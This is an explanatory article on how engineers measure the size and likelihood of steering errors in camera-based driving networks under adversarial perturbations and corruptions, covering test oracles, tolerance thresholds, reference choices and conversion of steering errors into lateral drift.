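# Measuring how large and how likely steering deviations are under adversarial inputs

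## Steering from camera images, adversarial inputs and the two quantities to measure

Many driver-assistance and self-driving systems use a neural network to steer from camera images of the road ahead. The network's output sets the angle of the front wheels, either directly or through other software. Fog, dirt on the lens or a pattern computed to mislead the network can alter the images and cause steering errors. Such a pattern is sometimes too faint for a person to notice. The *steering deviation* is the difference between the steering command given for the altered image and a reference command for the same situation. Engineers who test these systems measure the deviation's *severity*, which is its size in degrees of steering, metres of sideways drift or harm, and its *probability*, which is how often a deviation of a given size occurs.

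Much of this testing concerns lane keeping because, according to *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics* (2026), staying in the lane is critical to safety and the task suits controlled tests.

### From camera image to vehicle path

The camera delivers an image many times a second. A network turns the image into numbers, and a controller turns those numbers into a steering command. An actuator, the motor that moves the steering, carries out as much of the command as its limits allow. The car follows the resulting path, and its new position determines what the next image shows. Researchers most often test two designs, which differ in how much of this chain the network covers.

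An end-to-end steering model maps a camera image directly to a steering command. The standard test subject is Nvidia's DAVE-2, described in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016). Its network takes images from one front camera and outputs only 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. On a straight road r would be infinite, whereas 1/r passes smoothly through zero, from negative values for left turns to positive ones for right turns. The network has a normalising layer, five convolutional layers that extract visual features, and three fully connected layers, with about 250,000 adjustable weights in all. The team collected about 72 hours of human driving and adjusted the weights to reduce the mean squared difference between the network's command and the driver's. They also added shifted and rotated images, each labelled with the steering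 that would bring the car back into position within two seconds. They explain that without such examples of recovery, the car slowly drifts off the road.

DAVE-2, a small network from 2016, is still the usual test subject. *Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2019) called it the basis for most end-to-end approaches at the time. von Stein, Shriver and Elbaum (2023), in *DeepManeuver*, rebuilt what they call the "canonical" architecture for their simulator tests, and Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a network of the same type to steer a real Volkswagen Passat along a public street. The shared design makes results easier to compare, but they apply to only one small network with one camera. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, tested two more advanced driving agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, which combine several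 cameras with other sensors and control the throttle and brake as well as the steering.

The other common design splits the work into steps. *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato and Chen, 2022) described it as the industry standard at the time, and *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) set out the steps. The software crops the image to the road surface, a network finds the lane lines, and a fitting routine draws curves through them. The controller then plans a path, usually midway between the left and right lines, and computes the steering angle that best keeps the car on it.

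In this design the network detects lane lines, and a controller computes the steering angle from them. A manipulated image causes a steering error indirectly, by bending a detected line that the controller then uses. A lane detection score is therefore a poor guide to driving. The usual score counts a point on a line as correct if it lies within 20 pixels of the true line. Sato and Chen object that this rule gives distant points the same weight as near ones, and a line two lanes away the same weight as the edge of the car's own lane. In their attack examples, a detector called SCNN always scored higher than another, PolyLaneNet, but its output made it much harder to keep the car in the centre of the lane.

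Each steering command changes the next camera image, so it matters whether a test reproduces that feedback. In an *open-loop test*, the network processes recorded frames, so a wrong command doesn't affect the next frame. A *closed-loop test*, run in a simulator or a vehicle, reproduces the feedback. Bojarski and colleagues built a closed-loop simulator from recorded video by shifting and rotating each new frame to match the position the car would have reached under the network's steering.

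### Steering has no wrong class

Research on adversarial inputs grew up around classifiers, networks that sort images into categories. The US standards agency NIST (2025) separates classification, where the possible outputs are discrete, from regression, where they are continuous. Steering is regression. Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *UniAda*, set the two kinds of attack side by side. Write x for the image, τ for the change to it, m for the network and ε for the permitted size of the change. Against a classifier the attacker needs

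m(x + τ) ≠ m(x), with ‖τ‖ ≤ ε,

so that a picture of one breed of dog, say, comes out labelled as another. Against a steering network the attacker looks for the τ that maximises

|m(x + τ) − m(x)|, with ‖τ‖ ≤ ε.

The first condition either holds or fails. The second expression is a number, and almost any change to the image will make it slightly larger than zero, so someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as too large.

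Researchers define a successful attack on steering in different ways. *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (2020) used a threshold of 0.3 on the steering output. One attack moved the output by only 0.0731, which would have counted as a success with a threshold of 0.05. *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019) divided steering angles into classes for part of its experiments. A scaled angle of 0.15 separated "straight" from a turn, which put 70% of the images in the straight class. Under that rule, a shift from 0.14 to 0.16 counts as an error, but a shift from 0.2 to 0.9 does not. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) kept steering continuous and proposed an adversarial loss designed for regression. Zhang and colleagues report success rates at four thresholds, so readers can see how much the rate depends on the threshold.

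### Perturbations, corruptions and budgets

An *adversarial perturbation* is a change to the input, within stated limits, chosen to make the steering wrong. NIST calls the altered input an adversarial example and its use against a deployed model an evasion attack. A *corruption* is a change, such as fog, blur or noise, that is not chosen to cause an error. Lambertenghi and colleagues covered about forty corruptions of camera images, including sensor noise, defocus, rain, sun glare and false colour, each at five levels of severity.

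Corrupted and adversarial images may look alike, but an attacker chooses the adversarial ones. Defocus is on the list of corruptions for the Passat, for example, while Sahu and colleagues blurred their camera images to simulate an attack in which sound waves disturb the camera's image stabiliser. A corruption test shows how the system copes with one kind of bad image at one strength, whereas a test that optimises the perturbation gives the worst case that the search could find.

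An adversarial test also needs a *perturbation budget*, the limit on what the attacker may change. Without one the result is trivial, because *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* found that attack success reaches 100% when nothing restricts how far the image may change. One common budget limits the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any colour value in the image. A budget of ε = 8 allows each value to move by at most 8 steps, usually out of 255. Zhang and colleagues show a case with ε = 2 in which an invisible change moved the predicted steering angle from 0.1° to 21°.

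The other common budget confines the change to one surface but allows much larger changes there. Von Stein and colleagues altered only a roadside billboard, which filled about 1% of the image from 28 to 30 metres away, and divided it into a grid of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 or 15 by 15 coloured squares. Sato and colleagues used a patch on the road that imitated dirt. The patch could contain only greys darker than the lane markings, and it had to leave the markings intact.

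These budgets can't be converted into one another, so a 10° deviation under ε = 2 can't be compared with a 10° deviation caused by a billboard, and a deviation reported without its budget can't be interpreted. A cap on pixel changes also fits weather badly. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, point out that a cap loose enough to admit a night-time image also admits images that no camera could form. They replaced the cap with a single parameter s, which blends a clear frame (s = 0) into the same view in fog, at night or under a low sun (s = 1), and then searched for the worst setting, treating weather as a corruption whose strength an adversary may choose.

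### Test oracles

A *test oracle* is the rule for deciding whether an observed behaviour passes or fails a test. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) illustrates it with a small program that checks whether a year is a leap year. The program returns "false" for 1900. To judge that answer, the tester must know that 1900 was not a leap year, which follows from the written rule for the calendar. There is no written rule for judging a steering angle of 4° in a gentle bend, so the tester has to make one.

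Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define an oracle formally as a function from a sequence of test inputs and observed responses to true or false. The function may be partial, meaning that for some sequences it gives no verdict. For steering, the simplest oracle reports a failure when the deviation exceeds a threshold of so many degrees. Others use the position of the car:

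- Bojarski and colleagues counted a virtual human intervention whenever the car was more than one metre from the lane centre.
- Sato and colleagues required a sideways deviation of 0.735 m on a highway or 0.285 m on a local road, within the 2.5 seconds that they take as the average driver's reaction time.
- Ghalan and colleagues took half the lane width minus half the vehicle width, (3.500 − 2.164) / 2 = 0.668 m.

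A car 0.7 m off centre therefore fails under Ghalan and colleagues' rule but passes under Bojarski and colleagues' rule. Both rules may be correct, since lanes and cars differ in width, but a failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

Barr and colleagues also define two properties of an oracle by comparing it with a ground truth that is always right. An oracle is sound if everything it passes is truly acceptable, and complete if it passes everything that is truly acceptable. A steering threshold that is too loose makes the oracle unsound because dangerous behaviour passes, while one that is too tight makes it incomplete because harmless wobbles count as failures. Sometimes the problem is the quantity being compared. Ghalan and colleagues first judged each network by its single worst frame and found that they were rejecting networks that drove cleanly. This rule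 also ranked two of their test cases in the wrong order, which no change of threshold could fix.

### Five meanings of "how likely"

Published success rates look alike, since all of them are percentages, but they count different things.

| What the figure counts | Example |
|---|---|
| Share of frames in recorded drives | Zhang and colleagues: the steering error exceeds 3.5° in 96.3% of images |
| Share of repeated runs | von Stein and colleagues: a painted billboard sends the car off a straight road to the right in about 99% of simulator runs |
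| Share of conditions | Sato and colleagues: the road patch succeeds in at least 97.5% of 80 driving scenarios |
| Probability under random perturbations | Invented figure: with random noise of a stated strength on every pixel, the deviation exceeds 5° once in 10,000 draws |
| Chance that an attacker acts | The chance that somebody lays such a patch on a given stretch of road this year |

The share of bad frames does not give the share of bad runs. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a thousand bad frames may amount to a handful of independent events. Bojarski and colleagues kept only ten frames per second for training because a faster rate added little. The order of the errors also matters. If half the frames of a drive are wrong but the errors alternate between left and right, the car wobbles and stays in its lane, whereas the same number of errors in one unbroken stretch, all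 to the left, takes it out of the lane.

Repeating runs under one condition is little help in predicting results under another. The billboard figure in the table comes from DeepBillboard, an older attack that von Stein and colleagues reimplemented for comparison. On the same straight road, with the same network, it forced the car off to the right in 98.7% to 99.4% of runs, depending on the billboard's resolution, and off to the left in 0% to 0.6%. Each percentage is based on 500 runs. More runs would have made both estimates more precise, but neither could have been used to predict the other. The researchers attribute the gap to the training data, which contained more right turns than left.

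The share of conditions in which a steering network fails depends on which conditions the testers chose. Ghalan and colleagues tested clear weather, fog, night and low sun. A network that fails only in fog fails in a quarter of those conditions. That share is the same whether the car will be driven in a desert or on a foggy coast.

The gap between random and chosen perturbations is the widest. Suppose that for very small changes the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, with weights of equal size. A colour image of 200 by 66 pixels holds 39,600 values. If an attacker moves each value by ε in whichever direction pushes the steering to the left, the total effect is 39,600 times that of changing one value. If each value moves by ε in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the typical total is only the square root of 39,600, or about 199, times that of changing one value.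 The attacker's effect is therefore roughly 199 times larger for the same ε, and a random draw would practically never match it. Real networks aren't linear and their weights vary in size, so the ratio will differ. Still, a tiny probability of deviation under random noise doesn't protect against an attacker who computes the noise, nor does a huge deviation under attack show that ordinary sensor noise will ever cause one.

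Whether anybody will attack at all is a separate question. NIST explains that white-box tests, in which the attacker knows everything about the system, examine it against a worst-case adversary. These tests assume that there is an attacker. Sato and colleagues, for instance, assume one who has obtained the same lane-centring system and knows how it works inside. Their 97.5% is a success rate once the patch is on the road, and it doesn't measure how many roads will have one. One also can't simply multiply it by a guessed number of attackers, because a prepared attacker will pick a place where the patch works.

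### Why one quantity is not enough

A very large error in a single frame may hardly move the car. In the production system that Sato and colleagues tested, the actuator limits how fast the steering angle can change, so even a 90° steering command from one manipulated frame could turn the steering by at most 1.25° before the next frame arrived. At 45 mph, that shifts the car sideways by up to 0.3 mm. A small error can move the car much further if it persists. Ghalan and colleagues calculated that a constant error of 0.84° at 20 mph uses up the whole 0.668 m of room in the lane in 1.85 seconds. Someone who recorded only the largest deviation would wrongly rank the single-frame error as the worse of the two.

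An average over the drive has the opposite weakness, because it can hide a large but brief error. When Lambertenghi and colleagues shifted the white balance of the images fed to their network, the mean squared steering error was only 0.03 at the worst severity level, among the lowest in the study. At one moment, though, the command was off by 1.07, about a sixth of a full turn of the steering wheel. The car completed its route under that corruption even at the highest severity, but it might not have if the same error had lasted a few seconds.

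Sahu and colleagues varied how often frames were blurred. Transfuser strayed an average of 1.47 m from the lane centre when every frame was blurred, 0.13 m when every fourth frame was blurred, and 0.23 m with clean images. The difference between 0.13 m and 0.23 m may be chance, because the results come from a single simulated route. But blurring every fourth frame still reduced the driving score, which also penalises collisions and ignored traffic lights, from 100 to 18. The car held its lane but drove badly in other ways that measuring sideways drift would not have revealed.

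## Choose the reference against which steering counts as wrong

A steering deviation is the difference between two commands, so its size depends on which reference the tester subtracts. Suppose a human driver steered 3° left at one point on a recorded road. A network commands 5° left for the recorded frame and 9° left for an altered copy of it. Two other networks command 8° and 10° left for the altered copy. The deviation is 6° from the driver's angle, 4° from the network's own clean output, and zero from the average of the other two networks. With a tolerance of 5°, only the comparison with the driver produces a failure.

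A *false alarm* is a reported failure when the car drove acceptably, and a *missed alarm* is a reported pass when it did not. Changing the tolerance reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and it doesn't correct a wrong reference.

### The driver's angle and the network's own output

Using the human driver's angle as the reference requires no extra data collection, because recordings made for training already contain it. Udacity, an online school, released the dataset used in much of the early work. It pairs each frame from a camera behind the windscreen with the steering angle the driver applied at that moment. Since the driver's angle doesn't depend on the network, comparing against it also reveals errors the network makes on clean images.

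However, the recording shows only what one driver did, and other angles may have been just as safe. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, note that an image usually has no single correct steering angle, because a car can tolerate small variations. A frame-by-frame comparison can also count harmless differences in timing as errors. If the driver turns into a bend half a second before the network does, and both get round safely, the comparison shows one error at the start of the bend and another at the end.

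Using the network's output on the unaltered frame as the reference requires no driver or labels. It also isolates the effect of the perturbation, which suits research on attacks such as *UniAda*. But the clean output may be wrong. Suppose the road is straight, the driver steered 0°, and the network commands 8° to the right on the clean frame. If the perturbation reduces the command to 1°, the test records a 7° deviation even though the steering has improved. If the command stays at 8°, the test records no deviation even though the car is heading off the road. Reporting the clean output's error alongside the deviation takes almost no extra work and reveals both cases.

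### Agreement between several networks

In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) used other networks as the reference. This is differential testing, an old method of testing software by running several programs that should do the same job and looking for inputs on which they differ. The team trained three variants of DAVE-2 on the Udacity data. One copied the original design, one dropped a normalising layer and started from differently scaled weights, and one had fewer layers.

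Their tool starts from an image on which all the networks agree, picks one network j at random, and changes the image step by step to increase

Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ F_j(x)[c],

where F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to class c, the original answer, and λ₁ sets how strongly the search pushes network j away from it. The search also tries to activate neurons that earlier tests left inactive. It stops when network j gives a different answer from the rest, and the tool counts that image as an error. For the driving networks' main results, the tool could only make the whole image lighter or darker. In one case a network steered left in a bend but right, towards the guardrail, when the image was slightly darker.

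From 2,000 starting images per network, the tool found 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 images on which the three variants disagreed. These counts show how easily a search finds disagreement, not how often the networks disagree on ordinary dark images. The rule is also written for classes, and Pei and colleagues state no tolerance in degrees for steering, so a reader can't tell how far apart two commands had to be to count as a disagreement.

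This oracle needs no labels, but it needs at least two networks and misses every mistake that all of them share. Pei and colleagues consider shared mistakes unlikely because most networks are built and trained independently. That argument is weak for their own driving test, which used three versions of one design trained on the same recordings. Networks trained on the same lopsided data could well share a bias like the pull to the right that von Stein and colleagues found. Disagreement doesn't prove an error either, since two networks may take different safe lines through the same bend.

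### Relations between two inputs

Sometimes a tester doesn't know the right answer for either of two inputs but does know how the answers should be related. Nobody needs the value of sin(0.73) to check that a program returns the same number with the opposite sign for sin(−0.73). Such a rule is a *metamorphic relation*. If p is the program, f_I a change to the input and f_O the matching change to the output, the relation is

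p(f_I(i)) = f_O(p(i)) for every input i.

For steering, f_I might mirror the image, and f_O then reverses the sign of the angle. More often, f_I changes the weather and f_O leaves the angle unchanged, because the same road should get the same angle in rain.

**DeepTest.** Tian and colleagues applied blur, brightness, contrast, shifts, rotation, scaling, shear, fog and rain to Udacity images. They tested three networks from a public Udacity competition, called Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch. Requiring identical angles would have caused many false alarms, so they relaxed the relation to

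(θ̂ᵢ − θ_tᵢ)² ≤ λ · MSE_orig.

Here θ̂ᵢ is the human driver's angle for image i, θ_tᵢ is the network's angle for the altered image, and MSE_orig is the network's mean squared error on the original images. An altered image counts as an error when the left side is larger than the right. The method is called metamorphic, but the final comparison is with the human driver's angle.

The factor λ sets the tolerance, and the main results use λ = 5. The paper scales angles so that 1 stands for 25°. Chauffeur has a mean squared error of 0.06, so it may be wrong by up to √(5 × 0.06) = 0.55, or about 14°. Epoch has an error of 0.10 and may be wrong by up to about 18°, so the less accurate network gets the easier test. Both tolerances are very generous, since Ghalan and colleagues calculated that a constant error of 0.84° takes a car to the edge of its lane in under two seconds.

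The relation fails when the alteration changes the scene. An image rotated by 30° may require a different steering angle, and the correct one is unknown. Tian and colleagues therefore kept only the simple alterations whose overall mean squared error stayed close to that of the original images, within 0.03 in the main results. They did not filter rain and fog, which they assumed leave the correct angle unchanged.

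They counted 6,339 errors, checked them by hand, and judged 130 (2%) to be false alarms. They call this check subjective and approximate. It covered only the reported errors, so it gives no estimate of how many bad commands the generous tolerance let through.

**DeepRoad.** Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, objected that DeepTest's rain was a set of lines drawn over a dry scene and its fog looked like smoke. With unrealistic images, a tester can't tell whether the network or the test is at fault. They trained an image-generating network on frames from online videos of snow and heavy rain, and used it to redraw Udacity's sunny frames in those conditions. An inconsistency was any frame for which

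|DNN(i) − DNN(τ(i))| > ε,

where DNN(i) is the steering angle for the original frame, τ(i) is the redrawn frame and ε is 10°, 20°, 30° or 40°. This time the reference is the network's own clean output. DeepRoad can therefore count a frame on which the redrawn image improved the steering, which DeepTest would pass if the new angle was close enough to the driver's.

### What the tolerance does to the count

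An invented example shows how much the tolerance matters. Two networks each process ten altered frames. Network A's steering deviates by 0.4, 0.9, 1.6, 2.2, 3.1, 3.8, 4.7, 6.5, 7.2 and 9.0 degrees. Network B's deviates by 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 11, 12 and 14 degrees.

| Tolerance | Failures of A | Failures of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1° | 8 | 3 |
| 3° | 6 | 3 |
| 5° | 3 | 3 |
| 10° | 0 | 3 |

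Given the same twenty measurements, a tester would prefer network B if they chose 1° and network A if they chose 10°.

Published error counts are just as sensitive. When Tian and colleagues raised λ from 1 to 5 and then to 10, the number of errors in rain fell from 6,133 to 741 to 63. The variation in DeepRoad's counts for three networks from the Udacity project is more revealing.

| Weather and network | Over 10° | Over 20° | Over 30° | Over 40° |
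|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow, Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow, Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain, Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain, Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain, Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

In rain, Chauffeur and Rwightman have about the same number of failures at a threshold of 10°, but at 30° Chauffeur has four times as many. Autumn's count is the same at every threshold from 10° to 40°, so all of its more than five thousand failures are changes of more than 40°. If the steering range is 25° to either side, as Tian and colleagues give it, each of these changes covers more than four-fifths of the whole range. So many changes of that size, with none between 10° and 40°, look like one breakdown repeated in frame after frame.

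Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn did badly because it keeps no memory of earlier frames. Another possible cause is that Autumn first computes how the image moves from one frame to the next. If the generator draws snow or rain afresh in each frame, that step will pick up motion that no real camera would record. Rambo, the outlier in DeepTest with 4,112 of the 4,448 errors in fog, also works on differences between consecutive frames. Neither paper tests this explanation. If it is right, many of these failures come from a metamorphic relation that holds for single images but not for sequences.

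### Measures of the drive as a whole

Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella (2021), in *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing*, object to any fixed angle tolerance. They argue that it ignores the driving task and so indicates little about how well the car drives. An error of 5° may do no harm on a wide, slow road but take the car out of its lane on a narrow, fast one. One remedy is to derive the threshold from the lane width. Jahangirova and colleagues instead measured the driving itself.

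They began with research on human drivers, such as studies of drowsy or distracted people. They collected 126 metrics from 281 papers, including average speed, variation in lateral position and the number of line crossings, and kept 26 for their experiments. Most of the others needed something their simulator lacked, such as other vehicles or traffic signs, or had appeared in only one paper.

To test whether these metrics match people's judgments of driving quality, they recorded DAVE-2 on three simulated tracks, along with versions of it that they had degraded by altering the network. They cut the recordings into clips of 10 to 15 seconds, and 63 people rated the clips from 1 (very low quality) to 5 (excellent). Agreement between raters was only fair, and they dropped two questionnaires with lower agreement, leaving 96 clips.

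Of the 26 metrics, 25 correlated with the ratings on at least one track, and 13 correlated across all tracks combined. The first figure is weaker evidence than it may seem, because testing 26 metrics on three tracks gives 78 chances of a correlation, and about four would pass the 5% significance test by chance. Average distance from the lane centre had the strongest overall correlation, at −0.64, so people tended to give lower ratings the further the car strayed. The average steering angle had an overall correlation of −0.03, but the correlation was −0.55 on the gentle lake track and +0.47 on the winding jungle track. This supports the objection that a steering angle is hard to interpret without knowing the road.

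The next step was to turn the metrics into an oracle. A stretch of road x passes if every chosen metric stays within its own threshold:

m₁(x) ≤ t₁ and m₂(x) ≤ t₂ and … and mₙ(x) ≤ tₙ.

The thresholds come from clean drives. If the tester allows no false alarms, each threshold is the largest value the undamaged network produced on any stretch. If the tester accepts false alarms on a small share of stretches, a constraint solver searches for lower thresholds that catch more degraded driving. Jahangirova and colleagues set the thresholds with DAVE-2 and its degraded versions, then tested them on a different network, Chauffeur, and 33 degraded versions of it. They had already removed every version that crashed or crossed a line, so the oracle had to detect poor driving that stayed in the lane.

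| Oracle | Degraded versions caught | False alarms on undamaged Chauffeur |
|---|---|---|
| 2 metrics, 11% false alarms allowed on DAVE-2 | 33 of 33 (100%) | 7% of stretches |
| 7 metrics, 4% allowed | 24 of 33 (73%) | 0% |
| 4 metrics, none allowed | 33 of 33 (100%) | 25% of stretches |
| 7 metrics, none allowed | 33 of 33 (100%) | 39% of stretches |

The paper's main result, in the first two rows, is that the oracles caught 73 to 100% of degraded versions with 0 to 7% false alarms. But a degraded version counts as caught if the oracle raises an alarm on at least one stretch of the track, whereas the false-alarm rate is the share of stretches with a false alarm. The percentages imply 28 stretches, so 7% means that undamaged Chauffeur set off the alarm on two of them and would also have counted as caught under the rule for degraded versions. Only the 73% oracle separates good networks from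 bad ones over a whole drive, and its 0% false-alarm rate is based on 28 stretches of one track.

The last two rows show how thresholds can fit one network too closely. These thresholds gave no false alarms on DAVE-2 but many on Chauffeur. The problem appears when the oracle includes the fourth metric, variation in speed. Chauffeur may vary its speed differently from DAVE-2 without driving any worse.

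### Testing the oracle with known errors

An oracle is software, so testers can check it by causing failures on purpose. In *Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2022) checked the oracles of DriveFuzz this way. DriveFuzz is a tool that repeatedly alters simulated traffic scenes until a complete driving system misbehaves. Its oracles report collisions, speeding, running a red light, leaving the lane, and standing still for more than 60 seconds without a legitimate reason. For each failure, the team injected a matching error into 100 scenarios. They had another vehicle hit the car from behind, set the target speed above the limit, switched off traffic light detection, forced the steering to the left, and disabled the control module.

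The oracles missed only four cases, all among the 100 lane departures, and the team attributes these misses to a known fault in the simulator's lane sensor. Even zero misses in 100 trials is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3%. The injected errors were also large and easy to catch, such as a car forced to steer left, so the result doesn't show whether the oracle would catch a car that drifts slowly towards the line.

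Kim and colleagues also checked by hand and found no false alarms, but these scenarios all contained a real error, which left little room for a false alarm. Drives without errors are a better test, and the team made some for another purpose. Before using any of its 40 starting scenarios, it ran the driving system through each one unaltered and confirmed that the system reached its destination without misbehaving.

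DriveFuzz also computes a driving quality score, which falls with every hard acceleration, hard braking, hard turn or skid, and when the car gets close to other road users. Kim and colleagues describe a case that this score would miss, in which an attacker paints a false lane that curves off a straight road. A car that follows the lane smoothly on to the pavement may keep a good score, so the test must check the car's position as well as its smoothness. The position must come from a map or the simulator, because an estimate from the attacked camera would show the car well positioned in the false lane.

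### How a bad reference reveals itself

The clearest sign is that the oracle reports failures on an unperturbed drive, as happened with Ghalan and colleagues' worst-frame rule. If the car stays near the lane centre throughout that drive, the perturbation can't be the cause.

Another sign is a large error on unaltered images. If the network's output on those images already differs from the driver's angle by 6° on average, a 4° deviation from that output doesn't show harm. The tester should either exclude the frames with large errors and report how many there were, or use a better network.

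Some scenes allow several correct paths. At a fork or behind a parked van, one driver may go left while another waits. If the reference is a single recorded angle, a correct choice that differs from it counts as a failure. Traffic rules don't always determine which paths are acceptable. Kim and colleagues point out that crossing a yellow line is normally an offence but may be harmless when it avoids a collision. Evaluators should therefore visually inspect failures that cluster at junctions and obstacles before counting them. In such places, a range of acceptable positions is a better reference than an angle.

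The supposed ground truth may also be wrong. Three of the bugs that DriveFuzz found were in the simulator. One map listed a dead end blocked by gas tanks as a valid lane, and in another case the simulator failed to apply the steering commands it received, so the car ran into a building. The oracles reported misbehaviour in both cases, although the driving system did not cause it.

### Calibrating on clean runs first

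These findings suggest an order of work in which the tester settles the oracle before looking at any attacked run.

1. Record clean drives on the roads and at the speeds of the planned test. Repeat each drive, since simulators and vehicles vary from run to run.
2. Check by an independent measure, such as position on the map, that the car drove acceptably. One bad stretch among the clean runs would raise a threshold based on the largest clean value, and the oracle would then pass equally bad driving later.
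3. Compute the chosen quantity for every clean stretch, and compare the network's clean output with the driver's angle. If the clean errors are large, change the reference or the network before going on.
4. Set the threshold. Suppose the largest distance from the lane centre on 20 clean stretches is 0.41 m and the second largest is 0.30 m. A threshold of 0.41 m gives no false alarms on these stretches, and one of 0.30 m gives one in 20. Whatever the clean runs suggest, the threshold must stay below the distance at which the car leaves its lane.
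5. Count false alarms on clean drives that played no part in setting the threshold, preferably with a second network. State the number of stretches as well as the percentage.
6. Inject steering errors of known size, from barely noticeable to gross, and record the smallest that the oracle catches reliably. The results for small errors are the most useful ones for judging missed alarms.
7. Fix the threshold, run the perturbed tests, and inspect a sample of the passes as well as the failures. Report the counts at several thresholds.

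## Convert a steering error into metres of lateral displacement

The steering error needed to take a car out of its lane depends on the lane's width, the car's speed and geometry, and how long the error lasts. Clean runs show only how much a network's steering varies when nothing is wrong, so they can't supply this threshold. Researchers have made very different assumptions about these quantities, so at 20 mph one published threshold is 19.8° and another is 0.84°.

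### The room in the lane

The room on each side of a centred car is half the lane width minus half the car's width. Ghalan and colleagues got their 0.668 m this way, for a Tesla Model 3 in a 3.5 m lane. Sato and colleagues used a Toyota RAV4, which is 2.13 m wide with its mirrors. It has 0.735 m of room in a 3.6 m highway lane but only 0.285 m in a 2.7 m local lane.

These budgets assume that the car points straight along the lane. Turning a 4.7 m car by 4.6° about its centre brings its leading front corner about 18 cm closer to the line, so the corner can cross the line while the centre is still within budget. A tester who wants the whole car to stay in the lane should track the corners or use a smaller budget.

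### Treating the error as a change of heading

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *DeepBillboard*, took their limit of one metre from Nvidia's rule for human interventions. That is more room than any of the three lanes above offers. To turn it into degrees, they treated the steering error as the angle between the road and the car's direction of travel. A car that travels at speed v for a time t at an angle θ to the road moves sideways by

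d = v · t · sin θ.

At 40 mph (17.88 m/s), a car covers 3.58 m in 0.2 s. To move one metre sideways over that distance, it must travel at an angle θ to its original direction, where sin θ = 1/3.58, so θ is 16.24°. At 20 mph (8.94 m/s), it covers 2.95 m in 0.33 s, and the angle needed to move one metre sideways is 19.8°.

The camera takes 30 frames per second, so the 0.33 s corresponds to ten frames. The threshold is therefore based on an error that lasts ten frames, but Zhou and colleagues apply it to each frame separately, so a single frame above 19.8° counts as dangerous.

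The larger problem is that the calculation treats the steering angle θ as the car's direction of travel. When the front wheels turn by 19.8°, the car's heading changes gradually rather than immediately shifting by 19.8°. The experiments could not have exposed this mistake, because a person drove the car past the billboard and the team ran the network on the video afterwards.

### The kinematic bicycle model

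Ghalan and colleagues used the kinematic bicycle model, which replaces the two wheels on each axle with one and assumes that the tyres roll without slipping sideways. Let L be the wheelbase (the distance between the axles), δ the angle of the front wheel in radians, and Δδ a constant error in that angle.

1. The car's heading changes at a rate of (v/L) · tan δ, which is close to vδ/L for small angles.
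2. After t seconds, the constant error has turned the car away from its intended heading by Δψ = vΔδt/L.
3. A car with that heading error drifts sideways at v · sin Δψ, or roughly vΔψ = v²Δδt/L.
4. Adding up the drift from 0 to T seconds gives the sideways displacement, **y = v²T²Δδ/(2L)**.
5. Setting y equal to the room in the lane, B, gives the largest error the car can tolerate, Δδ = 2LB/(v²T²).

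With v = 8.9408 m/s (20 mph), L = 3.005 m, B = 0.668 m and T = 1.85 s, the steering tolerance is 0.0147 radians, or 0.84°. The network in the simulator outputs steering as a fraction of a 70° limit, so this tolerance appears in the paper as 0.0120.

The displacement grows with the square of time. At this speed, an error of 0.84° moves the car 5 cm in half a second, 20 cm in one second and 67 cm in 1.85 seconds. The displacement also grows with the square of speed, so the tolerance falls from 0.84° to 0.21° at 40 mph and 0.08° at 65 mph. A threshold in degrees is therefore valid for only one speed.

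The time T is the least certain input. Ghalan and colleagues chose 1.85 s based on the steering bias at which laps on their simulated highway began to leave the lane. With 1.5 s, a typical reaction time to a surprise, the tolerance would have been 1.28°. They report that every highway verdict stays the same within a range of T whose upper end is 1.7 times its lower end. They fitted T on the highway, so their second road, where they reused the value unchanged, is the fairer test of it.

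The model also becomes inaccurate at large angles, because real tyres slip. It implies a sideways acceleration of v² · tan δ / L. Front wheels turned by 19.8° at 20 mph would require 9.6 m/s², about the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road. An angle of 16.24° at 40 mph would require 31 m/s², which no ordinary car can reach.

### Steering-wheel degrees and road-wheel degrees

The bicycle model needs the road-wheel angle, but the Udacity dataset records the angle of the steering wheel, so a network trained on it predicts steering-wheel angles. The *steering ratio* is the steering-wheel angle divided by the road-wheel angle, and 15:1 is a reasonable assumption for a passenger car.

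The formula in *DeepBillboard* contains no steering ratio. The bicycle model shows how much that matters, using the Tesla's wheelbase and an error of 19.8° at 20 mph for 0.33 s:

- If 19.8° is a road-wheel angle, the displacement is 8.94² × 0.33² × 0.346 / 6.01 = 0.50 m.
- If it is a steering-wheel angle, the front wheels turn by only 1.32° and the displacement is 3.3 cm.

Neither interpretation gives the intended displacement of one metre. Under the second, the error would have to last about 1.8 s, through a long run of consecutive frames, to move the car that far. This could happen, since a car at 20 mph takes 3.4 s to cover the 100 feet over which Zhou and colleagues recorded their billboard.

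The steering ratio also affects how generous DeepTest's tolerance for the Chauffeur network is. At about 14°, it looks very generous next to 0.84°. If the 14° refers to the steering wheel's angle, as in the Udacity labels, it amounts to about 0.9° at the front wheels. That is close to Ghalan and colleagues' tolerance at 20 mph, but far too much at highway speed.

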